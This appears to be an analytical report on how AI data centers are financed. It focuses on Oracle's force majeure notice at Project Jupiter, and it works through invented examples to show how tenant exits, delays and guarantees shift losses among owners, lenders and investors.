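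The plan still needed a gas supply and a state air quality permit. In July 2026, the New Mexico Environment Department decided to hold a public hearing on the permit after strong public interest and complaints (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center*). The state land commissioner also rejected part of the project's plans that summer, a decision Peck lists among the setbacks that led to Oracle's notice.

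On August 23, the state Supreme Court halted the permit process until further notice (Davis, 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused*). Yucca Growth Infrastructure, one of the project's developers, asked the court to lift the halt temporarily so it could keep filing documents and meet its deadlines. The court unanimously refused (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court denies request from Project Jupiter developers to lift air*).

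The New Mexico Supreme Court rejected two challenges to the project on September 17 and let the permitting process resume, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges, allows permitting process* (2026). The 25-day halt alone would hardly derail a campus due in 2028, but the developers still had no permit and had to build the power plant.

### The loan's price before the notice

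A day later, news emerged that banks in the lending group, including Santander and Jefferies, were privately offering the Jupiter loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Healthy loans usually trade close to 100 cents. 钛媒体 attributes the prices to unnamed people who spoke to reporters. 高's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现* gives the same range and cites the Financial Times as reporting that banks had kept more Oracle-linked debt than they intended because they couldn't sell it. The Financial Times therefore probably published the quotes first too.

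At those prices, the whole loan would be worth about $16.0 billion to $16.4 billion, or $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion below face value. The banks may not have lost that much. The prices were private quotes, not completed sales, and a bank that holds the loan until Oracle's rent or a refinancing repays it may lose nothing.

The discount was still large for a short loan. If the loan runs for four years from November 2025 and is repaid in full and on time, a buyer who pays 90 cents on the dollar would earn roughly four percentage points a year more than one who pays full price. The loan originally paid about 2.5 points above the risk-free rate, so buyers apparently wanted more than twice the premium the first lenders accepted.

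News of Oracle's notice can't explain the price, because it came six days later. 高 points to Oracle's heavy borrowing and weakening credit, while 钛媒体 attributes the pressure on the loan to local opposition. Both could have mattered, since buyers already knew about the permit dispute and had little reason to pay full price when other Oracle-linked loans were available. Some lenders may have heard about the notice before reporters did, although none of the accounts of the price mentions this.

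### What Oracle asked for

Bloomberg first reported the notice on September 24. Early summaries differed on its purpose. KSL's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center* carried a wire report that Oracle wanted protection from potential cost increases. Wheatley, also relaying Bloomberg, wrote that Oracle wanted to delay payments if the campus missed its 2028 date.

Reuters' source gave a more precise account, which may reconcile the two. Oracle pays Blue Owl a lower rent while the project is under development and a higher rent afterwards. The notice would extend the period of lower rent, so the higher rent would start later but still run for its full original length.

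The source also said that Oracle can't terminate the lease "under any circumstances" and must secure the power and cover the project's debt costs. All three terms come from this one person's account to Reuters. Even if the lease bars termination, a bankruptcy court could let Oracle reject it, but nothing in the reports suggests that Oracle is close to bankruptcy.

Oracle told reporters that the project "remains on our planned schedule". Blue Owl said that the notice "does not change the financial commitments to this multi-year project", which confirms that Blue Owl received one. The statement is consistent with the source's account, under which Oracle would still owe every year of full rent. But it does not specify when that rent would start or whether Blue Owl accepts Oracle's claim.

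### What a delay would cost Blue Owl and its lenders

Blue Owl earns 9 percent a year on its equity during development and expects about 11 percent after completion, according to the same source. On $3 billion, that is about $270 million a year at first and $330 million later. The table shows how a one-year delay would affect those payments, assuming full rent is due for 15 years, a common length for data-center leases. The actual lease length isn't public.

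| Year after the planned opening | Campus opens on time | Campus opens a year late |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $330 million | $270 million |
| Years 2 to 15 | $330 million a year | $330 million a year |
| Year 16 | Original term has ended | $330 million |

Blue Owl would earn $60 million less in the first year and $330 million more in the sixteenth. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the later gain would slightly outweigh the early loss. The delay would leave Blue Owl worse off only at a rate above about 12 percent. This comparison overstates the benefit of the delay if Oracle would have renewed the lease after an on-time opening, because Blue Owl would then have collected rent in year 16 too. Blue Owl's investors may also want to sell their stake sooner, and an unfinished campus would be harder to sell.

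Oracle's duty to cover the debt costs matters far more to lenders. At an assumed rate of 6.5 percent, interest on a fully drawn $18 billion loan would be about $1.2 billion a year, roughly 20 times the $60 million that Blue Owl would have to wait for. If Oracle keeps paying that interest during a longer development period, the lenders lose nothing in the short run. If the notice also postponed those payments, the project company would have to find the money elsewhere.

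The reported terms point to the first outcome, but "debt costs" could mean interest alone or interest and principal. Payments that covered only interest would keep the loan out of default until it matured, but the full $18 billion would still have to be refinanced. The loan should mature around the end of 2029, so a year's delay could use up most of the time between the opening and the repayment date.

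### Can Oracle cite the lack of power it had to supply?

Oracle's responsibility for power doesn't rule out a force majeure claim based on a lack of power, because companies invoke force majeure to excuse failures in their own duties. If Blue Owl had been responsible for power, Oracle might not have needed the clause, just as CoreWeave owes no rent on an unfinished hall at Building 4.

Because the work at Jupiter is divided, Blue Owl's unit could finish the buildings on time while Oracle had no electricity to run them. If full rent starts under the lease once the developer has done its part, Oracle would owe that rent on buildings it couldn't use. This would explain why Oracle wanted extra time, although only the lease could confirm when full rent begins.

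Oracle would still have to show that it didn't control the cause and couldn't reasonably work around it. The Supreme Court's order and the land commissioner's decision are Oracle's strongest grounds, because government action is a common force majeure event and neither Oracle nor its developers could overrule it. *Oracle force majeure on US data center showcases AI infrastructure risks* (Rao, 2026) also attributes the problem to officials who delayed permits needed for power.

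Blue Owl could reply that the risk came from the power plan. A campus that burns gas on site needs an air permit and a fuel supply, and a company that takes responsibility for power may also have accepted the risk of not getting them. Peck notes that New Mexicans had fought the project since at least 2025. If Oracle signed the lease after the opposition began, Blue Owl could argue that Oracle should have expected a slow permit process.

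The permit application may also account for some of the delay. Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported in October that state staff had noticed that some estimated pollutant concentrations had doubled in new modeling of the fuel-cell plant. Regulators could reasonably take longer to review an application whose numbers had changed. Oracle would then have trouble blaming the state for all of the extra time, unless its lease treats a late permit as force majeure regardless of the cause.

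Oracle gave notice of a potential delay well before the 2028 date. It may still be on schedule, as it says, and have given notice early because a company that waits too long can lose its force majeure claim. If Oracle's lease allowed 30 days for notice and Oracle treated the court's August 23 order as the event, it would have had to give notice by September 22, two days before the story broke. This is only one possible explanation, because neither the actual deadline nor the date of the notice is public.

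In a note that Peck quotes, analysts at RBC Capital Markets wrote that Oracle's view of the risk had "shifted enough to warrant legal cover". Two weeks earlier, on its September 10 earnings call, Oracle had described the New Mexico project as "definitely on track", according to Ehsan (2026), in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*. RBC's reading is plausible, since Oracle must have known that a force majeure notice on an $18 billion project would worry lenders if it leaked, but a company can also send a protective notice about a risk it considers small.

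Oracle also has a business reason to want relief, because it can't charge OpenAI for computing until the chips have power. If the full rent started early, Oracle's costs would rise before the campus brought in any revenue. According to Wheatley, KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader told Barron's that investors feared a longer wait for revenue in Oracle's backlog. Ader also called Oracle's cash position the weakest among the major hyperscalers.

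### Protected lenders and cautious banks

*银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that people familiar with the loan described it to The Information as "well structured" for lenders. They said that Oracle would still owe its lease payments even if the project never got power. That protects lenders more than most of the leases and compute contracts described so far.

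This account could be consistent with Oracle's notice in two ways. The force majeure clause may delay the rent increase and leave the lower rent and debt costs in place, as Reuters' source suggests. Or the clause may not apply to any payment, in which case Oracle's claim would fail and the full rent would start on time. Lenders would keep receiving interest in both cases, but Blue Owl would gain from the second.

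These reassurances deserve some caution because the people who gave them may have had a stake in the loan. Banks trying to sell it at around 90 cents on the dollar would want buyers to know that Oracle has to pay. Even a lease without exits protects lenders only if Oracle can pay, and S&P had cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk in July.

One banker told The Information that the notice could still lead some banks to demand stricter protections or reconsider the risk of such loans. Even if the Jupiter lenders are safe, banks may worry that a weaker lease would let another tenant postpone payments that a bank's borrower needs. Lenders also learned that a hyperscaler will use its force majeure clause two years before a project is due, so they have good reason to read the clause more closely before making another loan.

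华尔街见闻 reported that lenders were examining contract terms more closely after the notice. Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG, which help administer the Jupiter loan, had become more cautious about data-center lending in general, according to two unnamed people. Their caution may have come as much from debt they were struggling to sell as from the notice.

The extra yield on bonds for data centers that Oracle would lease jumped on September 24, then fell part of the way back by the end of the day, according to Peck. This is consistent with investors first fearing a cancellation and then learning that Oracle was asking for a delay, but the price moves alone can't confirm that explanation.

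Oracle's bondholders have different interests from the project's lenders. Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, told Peck that a company wouldn't want to make lease payments on a project that doesn't exist yet and earns it nothing. If Oracle can postpone payments, it keeps more cash to pay its corporate debt, but the project company has less income. An investor who owns both kinds of debt could therefore gain on Oracle's bonds while losing on the project's debt.

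*AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026) warns that AI projects depend on so many loans, insurance policies and conditional payments that one failure can cause losses for several backers. If the reported terms are right, Jupiter is a less alarming example than it first appears, because the lease leaves Oracle with most of the cost of not having power. A similar delay would be much more dangerous if the tenant could stop paying altogether.

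### After the notice

Oracle showed reporters around the campus in October, but construction of the microgrid hadn't started because the developers were waiting for the air permit, according to Gentin's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). By the end of the month, the permit's timetable was in dispute. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called the timetable unrealistic and reported that neither the Environment Department nor the hearing officer would make an official decision about it.

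In early November, the state and the developers asked to postpone the public hearing. It was the first time the developers had sought to slow the permit process, according to *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality* (Gentin, 2026). Finished buildings on the campus still had no power.

The developers' request for a postponement could weaken Oracle's position, because a delay they asked for is harder to describe as outside their control. They had earlier asked the Supreme Court to let the process move faster, which supported the argument that the state was causing the delay. They may have had no better choice, since a rushed hearing could give opponents grounds to challenge the permit later. Oracle could argue that it shouldn't bear the consequences of the developers' request, but that argument would be weak if they were securing the permit on Oracle's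 behalf.

On November 5, Bloomberg reported that a bank was auctioning about $500 million of data-center loans, including a $25 million piece of the Jupiter loan. People familiar with the sale said the seller was the Dutch bank ING, which had not confirmed it. Ehsan calls the piece the first Stargate-linked debt to face an open price test. Stargate is the data-center venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The seller asked for sealed bids by November 19, a date that International Business Times' *ING Is Reportedly Selling $500 Million In Data Center Loans* (2026) also gives.

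An auction price would be better evidence than the private quotes from September, because buyers would be offering real money. But the piece is only about 0.14 percent of the $18 billion loan, and a fund might pay a higher price per dollar of debt for a small holding than for several hundred million dollars of the same loan. ING's decision to sell is weak evidence that it expected a loss. Most of the package had no connection to Stargate, nobody involved had described any of the loans as impaired, and banks often sell sound loans to reduce their exposure to one industry or free up capital.

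## How an exit or a delay becomes a creditor's loss

Oracle's reported promises at Project Jupiter mean that either the rent or the debt costs should be paid whatever happens, so the lenders have little loss to estimate. Under a weaker lease, the lenders' loss depends on how much debt remains when the tenant leaves, how much that tenant pays to exit, and how much rent the next tenant will pay.

An invented example puts numbers on this. A project company borrows $8 billion at 7 percent and repays it in equal yearly payments over 15 years, which is also the length of its lease:

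yearly payment = debt × rate ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + rate)^years) = $8 billion × 0.07 ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ 1.07^15) ≈ $878 million

The campus in this example, its tenants and its lenders are imaginary. Net rent, the rent left after the landlord's own costs, is $1.142 billion a year, and loan payments are $878 million. The debt service cover ratio, which is net rent divided by loan payments, is therefore 1.30, and the owners keep the remaining $264 million a year. The company also holds six months of loan payments, $439 million, in a reserve.

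### What the next tenant has to pay

The tenant leaves at the end of year 5. By then the project company has paid its lenders about $4.4 billion, but more than half of that was interest, and the company still owes $6.17 billion.

If the tenant pays no fee, the project company needs $878 million a year from a new tenant, which is 77 percent of the old rent. That percentage is 1 divided by the cover ratio of 1.30, so it doesn't depend on when the tenant leaves. With a cover ratio of 1.12, like Hyperion's, the new tenant would have to pay 89 percent of the old rent.

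A fee of two years' rent, $2.28 billion, cuts the debt to $3.89 billion if all of it goes to the lenders. Spreading that debt over the remaining ten years lowers the yearly payment to $553 million, which a new tenant could cover by paying 48 percent of the old rent.

A fee of two years' rent protects lenders less if the tenant leaves early, when the debt is larger. If the tenant left after one year, a replacement would have to pay at least 54 percent of the old rent to service the debt remaining after the fee was paid, compared with 28 percent after ten years. Clifford Chance recommends a fee large enough to clear the whole debt, which at the end of year 5 would be 5.4 years' rent.

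Bankruptcy produces a result between these two. With ten years of the lease left, the cap limits the landlord's claim for lost rent to 1.5 years' rent, or $1.71 billion. If the tenant's unsecured creditors recovered 30 cents on the dollar, the landlord would receive $514 million. The new tenant would then have to pay 71 percent of the old rent.

All of this assumes that the replacement tenant moves in on the day the old one leaves. If the campus stands empty for a year after an exit without a fee, and the lenders add the unpaid interest to the loan, the debt grows by $432 million. The new tenant must then pay 82 percent of the old rent if the lenders extend the loan by a year, and 89 percent if they don't.

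### Who loses first

If the old tenant leaves without paying a fee and the new one pays only 60 percent of the old rent, or $685 million a year, the owners stop receiving money at once because the loan payments come first. The reserve covers the yearly shortfall of $193 million for about two years and three months. Once it runs out, the project company defaults unless the owners put in new money, which non-recourse debt doesn't oblige them to do.

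The table shows the same losses as lump sums at the end of year 5, in billions of dollars, discounted at the loan's 7 percent rate. The 40 percent of rent missing over the ten years is worth $3.21 billion. Whatever the old tenant pays reduces that loss. The rest comes first out of the owners' future income, then out of the reserve, and the lenders bear what remains.

| How the tenant leaves | Tenant pays | Loss that remains | Owners' income | Reserve | Lenders |
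|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a fee of two years' rent | 2.28 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| In bankruptcy, paying 30 percent of the capped claim | 0.51 | 2.69 | 1.85 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Without paying anything | 0 | 3.21 | 1.85 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

The owners' equity in the project was worth $1.85 billion just before the tenant left. With the fee, the owners keep about half of that and the lenders lose nothing. Without it, the owners lose all their equity and the lenders lose about 15 percent of what the project company owes them.

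Lenders don't always share a loss equally. Suppose senior lenders, who have first claim on the project's money, hold three-quarters of the debt and junior lenders hold the rest. The junior lenders then bear the whole $0.92 billion loss, about 60 percent of their money. If the new tenant paid only 40 percent of the old rent, the junior lenders would lose everything and the senior lenders would lose about 21 percent.

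The more debt a project carries, the smaller the fall in cash flow needed to cause lenders a loss. 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍* summarizes a Brookings podcast in which Van Nieuwerburgh warned that a 10 percent fall in cash flow could wipe out the equity in a project financed with 90 percent debt, and that any further fall would start to damage the debt. In the invented project, rent would have to fall by 23 percent to eliminate the owners' income.

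### A year's delay

A late opening costs lenders much less than an exit, provided loan repayment is also postponed. If rent and repayment both start a year late and the lenders add the year's interest to the debt, the project company owes $8.56 billion. Its yearly payment over 15 years rises to $940 million, and its cover ratio falls from 1.30 to about 1.21.

The lenders lose nothing, because they earn 7 percent on the money they wait for. The owners' income falls from $264 million to $202 million a year and starts a year later. On these terms, a delay would have to last almost four years to bring the ratio down to 1. A project that began with a ratio of 1.12 would reach 1 after a delay of about 20 months.

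Many loans keep the same final repayment date despite a delay. The company then has 14 years to repay the larger debt, its yearly payment rises to $979 million, and the ratio falls to 1.17. The result is the same if the lease ends on a fixed calendar date.

The project company fares worst if the bank requires interest in cash during the delay. The year's interest is $560 million and the reserve holds only $439 million. Unless the owners contribute the other $121 million, the company will default on its loan even though its tenant is still bound to a 15-year lease. At Jupiter, Oracle would make up the shortfall, because it reportedly has to cover the debt costs.

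### Losses without an exit

A tenant's right to leave can cost creditors money even if the tenant never uses it. Suppose the $8 billion loan follows the same payment schedule but falls due at the end of year 5, as a bank loan might, and the tenant has paid all its rent. The project company then needs a new ten-year loan of $6.17 billion to repay the old one.

If lenders have become nervous and charge 9 percent, but still require a cover ratio of 1.30, they will lend only $5.64 billion. The owners must cover the $532 million shortfall, or the old lenders must extend the loan or accept a loss. The shortfall is far larger if the tenant can leave without a fee after three more years and the new lenders count only the rent due before then. Even at the original 7 percent, three years of rent would support a loan of $2.3 billion, little more than a third of the debt.

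*The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex*, a paper from the University of Chicago's Booth business school, describes the same mechanism across the industry. Long-term customer commitments work as "quasi-credit". They support a company's value, which supports the borrowing that pays for more infrastructure. If investors come to doubt that the commitments will last, values and borrowing capacity fall together, just when older loans need refinancing.

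### Turning the risk into a yield

Lenders can accept a weak exit clause if the interest rate pays them for it. The simplest estimate of a fair price is the loss they expect in an average year:

annual expected loss = yearly chance of exit × share of debt lost

In the invented project, an exit without a fee costs lenders 15 percent of the debt if the next tenant pays 60 percent of the old rent. If the chance of such an exit is 2 percent a year, the expected annual loss is 0.02 × 0.15, or 0.3 percent of the debt. A lender that would accept 7 percent interest on a loan with no exit risk should therefore ask for about 7.3 percent. On a debt of $6.17 billion, the difference is about $18.5 million a year.

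Applying the formula to an average rent can understate the expected loss, because the share of debt lost depends on the market when the tenant leaves. Suppose half of all exits happen in a good market, where the new tenant pays the full old rent, and half in a slump, where the new tenant pays 40 percent of it. The average new rent is 70 percent of the old one, which implies a loss of only about 2 percent of the debt. But the lender loses nothing in the good market and about 41 percent in the slump, so the expected loss is about 20 percent. Higher rent in the good market doesn't offset the loss in the slump, because the lender is never repaid more than it is owed.

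Investors also want compensation beyond their expected loss if the loss is likely to come when their other investments are doing badly. Van Nieuwerburgh finds signs of this risk in the shares of data-center property companies, whose beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the stock market, rose from roughly 0.5 to around 1 in recent years. Shares react to much more than tenants' exits, so this is only indirect evidence about loans, but it suggests that a lender should not treat data-center losses as independent of its other investments.

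CoreWeave's loans show roughly how much more lenders charge when the customer is weaker. According to Wing's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), the company can borrow at 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate against a hyperscaler's contract, and at 4.5 to 5.5 points above it against weaker customers' contracts, on broadly the same hardware. Wing is a venture-capital firm, not a lender. If lenders expected to lose half their money when a customer failed, the weaker customers would have to be 4.5 to 6.5 percentage points more likely to fail each year for expected loss alone to explain the gap. Some of the gap probably compensates lenders for other things, such as the difficulty of selling the loans.

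### How losses spread between companies

A lender can price its own project correctly and still miss a risk from the tenant's other contracts. Suppose the tenant in the invented example is a neocloud that leases two identical campuses, East and West, from landlords that have each borrowed $8 billion from a different bank. Each campus serves one AI company, which pays the neocloud $1.6 billion a year. For each campus, the neocloud spends $1.142 billion a year on rent and $250 million on power and staff. For simplicity, the neocloud has already paid for its chips.

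When East's customer stops paying, the neocloud shuts down the East campus to save on power and staff. It then has $1.35 billion a year to pay $2.28 billion of rent. If it divides the money equally, each landlord receives 59 percent of its rent, short of the 77 percent that each needs to pay its bank. West's landlord is then short of money even though West's customer still pays in full.

Two things could protect the bank that lent to West. If the neocloud had $1.5 billion in cash, it could cover the missing rent for about 19 months, perhaps long enough to find a new customer for East. Or it could file for bankruptcy, reject the East lease and keep the West lease, because West's customer pays enough to cover West's rent. East's lenders would then bear the loss, and the capped claim would compensate them for part of it.

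Real companies have many more of these links. *Clouds of Credit* (Van Nieuwerburgh and Su, 2026), a working paper that the US National Bureau of Economic Research published in November, traces them across the AI industry. It maps the financing obligations outstanding in mid-2026 among companies whose contracts link their payments, then models how the network would change as the industry expands, according to Nordqvist's (2026) *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread across companies*.

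For existing obligations, they find substantial equity cushions. When a company loses a customer's payments, its equity can absorb some of the loss before it stops paying its own creditors, just as equity protects lenders within a project. This is the most reassuring evidence so far that one missed payment wouldn't bring down a whole chain of borrowers. But a cushion that looks substantial across the industry can be thin in particular places, such as Hyperion, which is financed with about 90 percent debt.

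The modeled expansion reduces this protection. Debt pays for nearly 60 percent of it, a share calculated by the model rather than observed in real projects, and this raises leverage, or companies' reliance on borrowed money. An earlier Morgan Stanley projection, which Van Nieuwerburgh cites, had debt supplying about 40 percent of investment, though the two figures cover different periods and companies. If debt pays for 40 percent of an asset's cost, the asset can lose 60 percent of its value before lenders lose anything, compared with only 40 percent if debt pays for 60 percent.

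Van Nieuwerburgh and Su then ran the network model in a low-productivity scenario, once with payment problems spreading between key companies and once without. Private losses, meaning those of investors and companies, were roughly 30 percent lower without the spread. A lender that tested each of its loans separately would miss the losses the spread adds.

Nordqvist points out that the test assigns no probability to the scenario. The test therefore gives evidence about how much the links could worsen a bad outcome, but it can't provide the yearly chance of exit used in the expected-loss formula.

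### Who would bear a wider loss

Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago, estimates creditors' losses under a severe scenario in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. AI-linked shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value, but creditors lose only about $60 billion to $140 billion, because a fall in share prices doesn't stop a financially sound tenant from paying its rent. Hepp presents the scenario as an illustration, not a forecast.

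Creditors' losses look small next to shareholders' losses, but they could be heavy for some lenders. Hepp counts about $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds, $250 billion of project and data-center finance, $200 billion of private credit, $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities, and $35 billion borrowed against chips and similar assets. The private-credit figure is an estimate, since these lenders disclose little. The losses would come to about 6 to 13 percent of all this debt. Hepp expects strong companies' bonds to fall in price before any default. If none of the hyperscaler bonds defaulted, the same losses would equal roughly 11 to 26 percent of the remaining debt.

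Most of the permanent losses would fall on private-credit funds and specialist AI-infrastructure funds, and through them on the pension plans, university endowments and insurers that invest in them. Banks are usually senior lenders, so other investors would lose money before they did. In 许's account of the podcast, Van Nieuwerburgh says that companies have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt through off-balance-sheet structures and that banks hold $700 billion to $800 billion of it. That gives a more worrying impression of the banks' position, but a bank can hold a lot of debt and still be among the last to lose money. The senior lenders in the invented project, for example, would be safe if the next tenant paid 60 percent of the old rent, but not if it paid 40 percent.

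A guarantee moves the loss to another company, but it doesn't help much if that company is in trouble for the same reason. In June 2026, the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone set up a company to raise $35 billion of debt, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the company can sell the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover any shortfall on the senior debt. A slump that stopped Anthropic from paying could also flood the market with used chips and reduce Broadcom's sales. Hepp compares Broadcom to the insurers that guaranteed risky bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is a little harsh, because those insurers sold little except guarantees, while Broadcom also has a large software business.

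Hyperion has a similar weakness, because both the rent and the guarantee come from Meta. Other projects may share it. According to BIS's *Financing AI infrastructure boom on and off balance sheet borrowing*, hyperscalers commonly lease data centers from ventures they partly own, and may also provide guarantees. (BIS is the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.)

Any losses may take years to appear. Unlike banks in 2008, many lenders to AI infrastructure don't rely on short-term funding that investors can withdraw overnight, and private loans seldom change hands. Hepp expects a gradual series of failed refinancings, delayed projects, private restructurings and lower fund valuations. This slow pace would give lenders time to negotiate and landlords time to find other tenants. But a fund could also keep valuing a loan near its full amount long after the tenant had started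 looking for a way to end its lease.

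## What lenders ask for in return

A lender that can't remove an exit right from a lease can ask somebody else to bear part of the risk. These are the usual protections against exits and delays.

| Protection | Risk it covers | Who pays | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination fee that clears the debt | The tenant leaves early | Tenant | The tenant is bankrupt, or its exit right carries no fee |
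| Lender consent to lease changes | The developer weakens or ends the lease | Developer, in lost flexibility | The tenant uses a right it already has |
| Direct agreement | The developer defaults and the tenant wants to leave | Lenders, if they choose to fix the default | Money can't fix the problem in time |
| Completion guarantee | The building costs more than planned | Developer's parent company | The parent runs short of cash |
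| Interest reserve | Rent starts late | Project company, mostly with borrowed money | The delay outlasts the reserve |
| Faster repayment of principal | The tenant leaves late in the loan, or refinancing fails | Owners, who receive less cash early on | The tenant leaves or pays late in the first years |
| Rating trigger | A company's credit weakens | Borrower | The borrower can't afford the stricter terms |
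| Delay insurance | Damage delays the opening | Developer, through premiums | The cause is a permit or a late delivery |
| Backstop | The tenant stops paying | Guarantor | The guarantor's duty hasn't started, or it is in trouble too |

### Keeping the tenant bound

Clifford Chance recommends an exit fee large enough to repay the debt. This protects lenders best when a solvent tenant chooses to leave. It doesn't help when the tenant can leave without paying, as CoreWeave can by canceling Building 4 for late delivery.

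To protect lenders from their own borrower, loan agreements usually bar the project company from changing or ending the lease without the lenders' consent. Otherwise, a developer could accept a shorter lease in return for higher rent now, which might suit owners who plan to sell soon but would leave no lease covering the last years of the debt. At Building 4, a consent right could stop the landlord from ending the lease after a fire, but CoreWeave could still use its own right to end it.

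A direct agreement is a contract between the lenders and the tenant, who otherwise have no contract with each other. Suppose the project company stops paying its contractor, work halts, and the tenant gains a right to cancel. Before cancelling, the tenant must notify the lenders and give them time beyond the developer's own deadline to fix the default. The lenders can pay the contractor or replace the project company, and the tenant has to accept the new landlord and keep paying rent. Tenants agree to this partly because the lenders promise to honor the lease. Lenders would normally step in only if the lease was worth more to them than the repair would cost. If the project is waiting for a grid connection, the lenders can't deliver it any faster than the developer could.

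Some projects need a similar agreement higher up the chain of ownership. At TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in New York, the project company that leases buildings to Fluidstack rents its land from another TeraWulf company, which rents it from the owner. If either lease ended, Fluidstack could lose its building, and the lenders could lose the rent they rely on. TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes an agreement under which nobody can end either lease without first notifying Fluidstack, which may fix the default itself and may stay on its existing terms.

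### Paying for a late building

A completion guarantee obliges the developer's parent to supply the money to finish the project. TeraWulf gave one at Lake Mariner. By August 2026, it expected to spend about $9.1 million per megawatt, up from $8.6 million when it borrowed in October 2025, according to The Block's *TeraWulf's HPC leasing revenue jumps 52%, widening lead over bitcoin mining*. The increase comes to about $180 million on the roughly 360 megawatts that Fluidstack leases.

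TeraWulf had only about $45 million of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so its guarantee depends on its ability to raise new money. In April, it raised about $1.04 billion by selling shares at $19 each. By early November the price was $11.70, according to 凤凰网's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026). At that price, raising the same sum would have taken about 60 percent more shares. A serious construction problem would probably push the price down further, just when lenders needed the guarantee.

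An interest reserve pays lenders while the project has no rent. For its next project, a 401-megawatt campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, TeraWulf plans to sell about $5 billion of bonds and add about $1 billion of its own equity, *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026) reported on December 4. The tenant, Anthropic, will start paying rent in stages between late 2027 and mid-2028. At an assumed interest rate of 8 percent, 18 months of interest on the bonds would cost $600 million, a tenth of all the money raised, and another six months would add $200 million. Much of a reserve is money that the project company borrows from the lenders and pays back to them as interest.

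Insurance covers a narrower set of delays. Standard delay policies pay for lost income only if physical damage, such as from a fire or storm, holds up the opening, and only after a waiting period. A policy might cover the delay if a transformer burned on the site, but not if the manufacturer shipped it late. It would not cover a delay caused by a dispute over an air permit like the one at Project Jupiter.

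### Faster repayment at CleanSpark

In September 2026, the bitcoin miner CleanSpark sold a $2.3 billion bond to build a data center for Meta. The bond pays 7.875 percent interest a year and repays principal in stages. Investors paid 98.5 cents on the dollar, so CleanSpark received $34.5 million less than it has to repay. On a five-year bond that repaid all its principal at the end, that discount would raise the yield to about 8.25 percent. Staged repayment raises the yield a little further, because investors recover the discount sooner.

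CleanSpark had to offer "big concessions" to get financing, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Staged repayment is a useful concession for lenders worried about what happens when a lease ends, because the project company owes less by then. But it takes more of the project's cash in the early years.

Suppose a project with this bond has $300 million a year to pay its lenders and repays 4 percent of the original principal each year. Interest in the first year is about $181 million, so the cover ratio would be 1.66 if no principal were due. The first $92 million principal payment reduces it to 1.10. After five years the company owes $1.84 billion instead of $2.3 billion, so lenders would lose less if the tenant left. In the first year, though, the principal payment leaves them more exposed to a few weeks of late rent.

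### Volta's debt and its rating provision

Volta Infrastructure has less certain income to borrow against. Anthropic agreed to buy $10 billion of computing from it over six years, and Volta expects to supply part of that from a campus in Tydal, Norway, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer's $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease*. The bitcoin miner Bitdeer owns the campus and has leased it to Volta for 16 years.

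Stanciuc (2026), in *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout*, reported that JPMorgan was sounding out lenders for the package in August 2026. The debt came to market in October with high interest rates and a credit-rating provision. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, took these terms as evidence that lenders were skittish.

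Some provisions tie the terms of a loan to a credit rating. If the rating falls, or the borrower fails to obtain one by an agreed date, the lenders may receive a higher interest rate, extra security or early repayment. The provision may also stop payments to the owners, which is often the most useful remedy because it keeps cash in the project. A higher interest rate can backfire because the borrower has to pay it after its credit has already weakened. One extra percentage point on $5 billion costs $50 million a year.

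Volta's lenders also have to decide how much to rely on Anthropic renewing its contract. At an assumed interest rate of 9 percent, repaying $5 billion in equal yearly payments would cost about $1.1 billion a year over six years, or about $600 million a year over 16. The six-year schedule would repay the loan within the term of Anthropic's contract but leave Volta less cash for rent and power. Volta could comfortably meet the 16-year schedule only if it kept Anthropic or found another customer for the last ten years.

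### What Google owes if Fluidstack stops paying

A backstop from a stronger company can help with both problems. In August 2025, Google signed a separate agreement for each of two Lake Mariner buildings that Fluidstack had rented from TeraWulf on ten-year leases. It guaranteed up to $1.8 billion, about half of the $3.7 billion of revenue TeraWulf expected from the leases. When Fluidstack leased a third building, Google raised its guarantee to $3.2 billion, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack*, a note from TeraWulf's law firm. TeraWulf sold the same amount of bonds in October.

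Google's guarantee takes effect one building at a time, as each lease starts. The Block reports that TeraWulf finished the first of the three buildings in June 2026, which activated $600 million of Google's support. By then, bondholders had waited about eight months, and more than 80 percent of the guarantee was still inactive.

During construction, TeraWulf's lenders have a smaller form of protection. Google received warrants to buy about 41 million TeraWulf shares at one cent each, and agreed to pledge them to the lenders until its guarantee took effect. The shares were worth about $480 million at the early November price, but their value would also fall if the project failed.

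After a missed rent payment or an insolvency, Google has 30 days to check the landlord's claim and generally has two options:

- It can let the landlord end the lease and pay a termination fee, up to a limit that depends on the date.
- It can pay the overdue rent and take over the lease as the new tenant.

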